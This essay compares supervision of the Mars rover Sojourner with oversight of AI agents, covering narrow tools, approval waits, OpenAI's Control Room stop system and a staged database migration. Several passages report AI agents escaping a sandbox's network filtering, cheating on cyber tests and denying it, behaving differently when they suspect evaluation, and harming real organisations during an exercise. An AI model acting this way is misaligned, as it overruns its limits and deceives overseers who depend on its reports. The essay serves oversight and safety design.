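Designers can limit what an agent is able to do. For example, they can give it a tool that refunds a single order, up to 50 dollars, instead of access to a shop's whole payment system. The reviewer then has to understand only the tool's limits, and most refunds may need no review. A companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists "least privilege" as the first of ten principles for managing agents. It means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

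Narrow tools limit what an agent can do, and a coding agent that cannot write arbitrary code is not much use. A reasonable compromise is to allow any code inside a sandbox that contains nothing valuable and require narrow tools for any action that affects the outside world.

Permitted actions can still add up to a forbidden result, as they did with the auditor's invoices. The sandbox may also have a hole that lets the agent act without using the approved tools. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that used a gap in its sandbox's network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot.

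### A wait that people can drop

No deadline or budget could shorten the radio delay between Earth and Mars. The delay was not the main reason Sojourner received one plan per sol, but JPL's engineers knew from the start that it ruled out live steering, so they built a rover that could stop itself. A software team that expects to be able to step in at any moment has less reason to build automatic stops, and may find out that it needed them only when something goes wrong overnight.

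Making an agent wait for approval is a choice, and it costs money because an agent that sits idle overnight produces nothing. Monitoring also costs money. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the extra computing is considerable even for a company of OpenAI's size. A company under pressure can save money by cutting such checks, just as users save time by turning off permission prompts.

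Companies can make the wait harder to drop by taking the choice away from whoever is under pressure. They could set a database to block the deletion of a table until 24 hours after the request, or until a second person agrees. An administrator can change such a rule, so it is weaker than a physical limit like Sojourner's signal delay, but changing it takes effort and can leave a record. The signal delay applied to every command, trivial or dangerous, while a company can limit the wait to irreversible actions and let the agent do other work in the meantime.

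The fast connection also has the advantage that a stop order can arrive within seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November 2026, that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The Chinese news report *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (凤凰网, 2026) explains that a monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software checks whether it still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay comes from stored copies of earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

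A stop order sent to Sojourner on landing day would have taken about ten and a half minutes just to reach Mars.

This comparison favours the agent too much because it ignores how much each machine can do before the stop order arrives. At its top speed, Sojourner could have driven about 4.4 metres in those ten and a half minutes. In 35 seconds, an agent may be able to send hundreds of emails or delete a folder that took years to fill. A quick stop can limit a long-running mistake, but it will usually come too late to prevent the damage from a single destructive command.

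The 35 seconds also begin only after a person or a monitoring system has decided to stop the job. In the incident Stan describes, on 20 September 2026, the monitoring system raised an alert roughly 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through to the chatbot. A staff member acknowledged the alert within another three minutes, but the training run, which should have stopped by itself, kept going. Staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

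The incident predates OpenAI's announcement of Control Room, so it is not a test of the new system, but it shows that a fast connection is little help if the automatic stop fails and people are slow to step in. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. This rule directly addresses slow human responses, because the process needs a human decision to continue.

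### Conduct when someone may be checking

Sojourner's errors were accidental. How much its gyroscope drifted did not depend on whether anyone would look at the pictures, and nobody had arranged the rocks to mislead the rover. Engineers could therefore measure its errors on some drives and expect similar ones on others.

A supervisor who approves an agent's work only occasionally relies on the same inference, checking some of the work and assuming that the rest resembles it. That assumption fails if the agent behaves differently when it detects a check. This difference threatens the analogy more than any of the others.

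Agents can misreport what they have done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, in which all five frontier models cheated on cybersecurity tasks and most would not admit it when asked. Sojourner's position reports were often wrong too, but a false denial is harder to correct for than a drifting gyroscope because it has no steady error to subtract.

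Agents can also suspect that they are in a test. In 96 percent of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

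A measure that counts only cases where the model acted on this possibility gives a lower figure. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audits, in which investigators examined the model's internal states as well as its words. In 43 percent of the transcripts, they found signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were 32 to 36 percent. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates in what direction, or by how much, the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, since a supervisor needs to know whether unchecked work is likely to be worse than checked work, and by how much.

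A model that suspects it is being tested can take worse actions in the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Mythos 5, an earlier model, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

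In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

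The rate of 9 in 43 can't be used to predict how agents would behave in ordinary office work, because the task called for hacking and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The second finding matters more for approval, because an agent could truthfully tell a supervisor who asked that its next step might harm someone, and still take that step.

Finally, an agent may read instructions that an attacker has planted, such as the supplier's note in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example. The attacker may also target the reviewer. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers at Google DeepMind who expect attacks that tire people with requests or give them harmless-looking summaries to approve.

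The most promising answer is to use controls that work whatever the reason for an agent's behaviour. An agent without a password cannot use it, whether it has misunderstood the task, suspects a test or is following an attacker's note. Records that the agent cannot access also work regardless of its reasons. Supervisors can also closely inspect randomly chosen pieces of finished work, without announcing which, so that the agent has less chance to behave well only on work that will be inspected. Developers can try to train agents to behave consistently, and Anthropic's written principles for Claude include behaving the same whether or not it thinks someone is observing it. The audits suggest that developers cannot yet rely on this consistency.

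Even together, these controls do not put the people overseeing an AI agent in the position that Sojourner's operators were in. Bengio and colleagues say that the controls they describe address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. They leave out agents that work exactly as engineered but effectively pursue the wrong goals. JPL never had to consider such a case with Sojourner, so the rover's record offers no evidence about how well occasional approval would work in it.

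### Ten people for one rover

At least ten people operated Sojourner, not counting the scientists who chose the targets and the people who ran the lander. AI agents are attractive partly because one person can supervise several at once.

If each of the ten people spent eight hours a sol on the rover, one slow machine would get 80 hours of human work a sol. A person who divides an eight-hour day among ten agents has 48 minutes for each, a hundredth as much. That person also has no colleague to notice mistakes, and has to recall what each agent was doing when switching to it.

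Some of the 80 hours went on work that an agent's supervisor doesn't have to do, such as locating the rover by fitting a model of it over its picture. Supervisors can also share effort across agents. Ten agents that handle refunds can use the same restricted tool, so someone has to design and check its limits only once. But ten copies of a model may all make the same mistake or obey the same planted instruction, so a fault in one agent is a reason to pause the rest until someone has investigated it.

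A company can also choose how many agents to run based on how much its people can review. If a careful review of one agent's day takes an hour, and a person can do four before their attention fades, that person should supervise at most four agents whose mistakes would be serious. They could still take on a few more whose work is easy to reverse.

Bengio and colleagues favour relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability, which would also let one person supervise more agents. This is sensible if the agent has proved reliable in real work, but test results deserve less weight when the agent may have suspected it was being tested.

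### When nobody answers

A parked rover is usually safe. Nothing else on Mars was waiting for Sojourner to finish a task, and it could stay put while people on Earth decided what to do. Even when it was partway up a rock on sol 7, the planners were worried about its stored programme rather than about it standing still.

An agent that stops halfway through a change to a live system may leave the system worse off than if it had finished or never started. Control Room stops a job by refusing its next request for output, but it does not reverse what the job has already done. If the agent has just sent a long-running command to another computer, that command may well continue with no agent left to check the result.

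OpenAI also designed Control Room to stop model output if Control Room goes down. This is a sound way to contain a dangerous model, but it means an agent can be cut off at any moment for reasons unrelated to its work. In research, a sudden halt may waste only some computing. Anyone who applied the same rule to agents that maintain hospital records would first have to make sure that every possible stopping point was safe. Bengio and colleagues likewise treat reversible action as part of what makes an agent interruptible.

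### A database migration in stages

A database migration, which changes how a database stores its information, shows how to do this. Suppose an agent has to convert the prices of an online shop's million past orders from dollars to cents.

The simplest method is to overwrite the prices, 10,000 at a time. If the agent stops after 40 of the 100 batches, 400,000 prices are in cents and 600,000 are still in dollars, and the shop's software cannot distinguish them. If the software reads every price as dollars, it will treat a converted 20-dollar order as a 2,000-dollar one, and a customer who returns the goods may get far too large a refund.

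A safer plan leaves the old prices unchanged and puts the new ones in a second column. The agent first converts a copy of the database as a dry run. A separate script, which the agent cannot edit, then compares the two columns row by row. Suppose 999,640 prices convert correctly and 360 fail because the price field contains a word. The person sees these results before approving anything and decides what to do about the 360 failures.

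The live change then happens in stages. First, the shop's software starts recording every new order in both columns. The agent then fills in the second column for old orders, one batch at a time. The database treats each batch as a transaction, so either all of its changes take effect or none do. If the worst batch in the dry run had 14 failures, the person might tell the agent to stop at 20, much as Curiosity's drivers set its tilt limits.

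If the connection drops during batch 41, the database keeps the first 40 batches and discards the unfinished one. The shop is still using the old column, so customers notice nothing, and the agent can wait a week for an answer.

Waiting becomes dangerous once the shop switches to the new column, because a wrong price could produce wrong refunds until someone responds. The person therefore has to decide beforehand what should happen if a price is wrong and nobody responds.

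| Stage | What the person approves | What happens if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run on a copy | Nothing yet, since the copy is disposable | The agent waits |
| Filling the second column | The plan, the dry run's results and the failure limit | The agent finishes the batches, or stops at the limit |
| Switching to the new column | The switch and the conditions for reversing it | If errors pass a set level for five minutes, the software switches back |
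| Deleting the old column | The deletion itself, some weeks later | The old column stays |

The person makes three decisions and does not have to approve any of the 100 batches individually. At every stage, if the person does not reply, the agent does what the person chose in advance, which is not always to stop.

The plan also needs a rollback point, a known state that people can return to. A full backup from just before the migration can serve as one, but if the shop takes 500 orders an hour, restoring that backup six hours later would erase 3,000 orders. The old column is a better rollback point while the software keeps it up to date, and the backup is there in case the agent damages that column too.

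Sojourner's closest equivalent was a change to its own software. According to NASA's command dictionary, the rover held the pieces of a patch in temporary storage and accepted a piece only if the memory to be replaced had the expected contents. A separate command then applied all the pieces, but only if their number and total length matched what the operators had specified. If they did not match, or if the rover shut down before that command, it lost the pending pieces and kept its old software. An error while the rover was writing the patch into memory could still have done damage, and the engineers had provided the much simpler Rover Lite for use if memory was corrupt.
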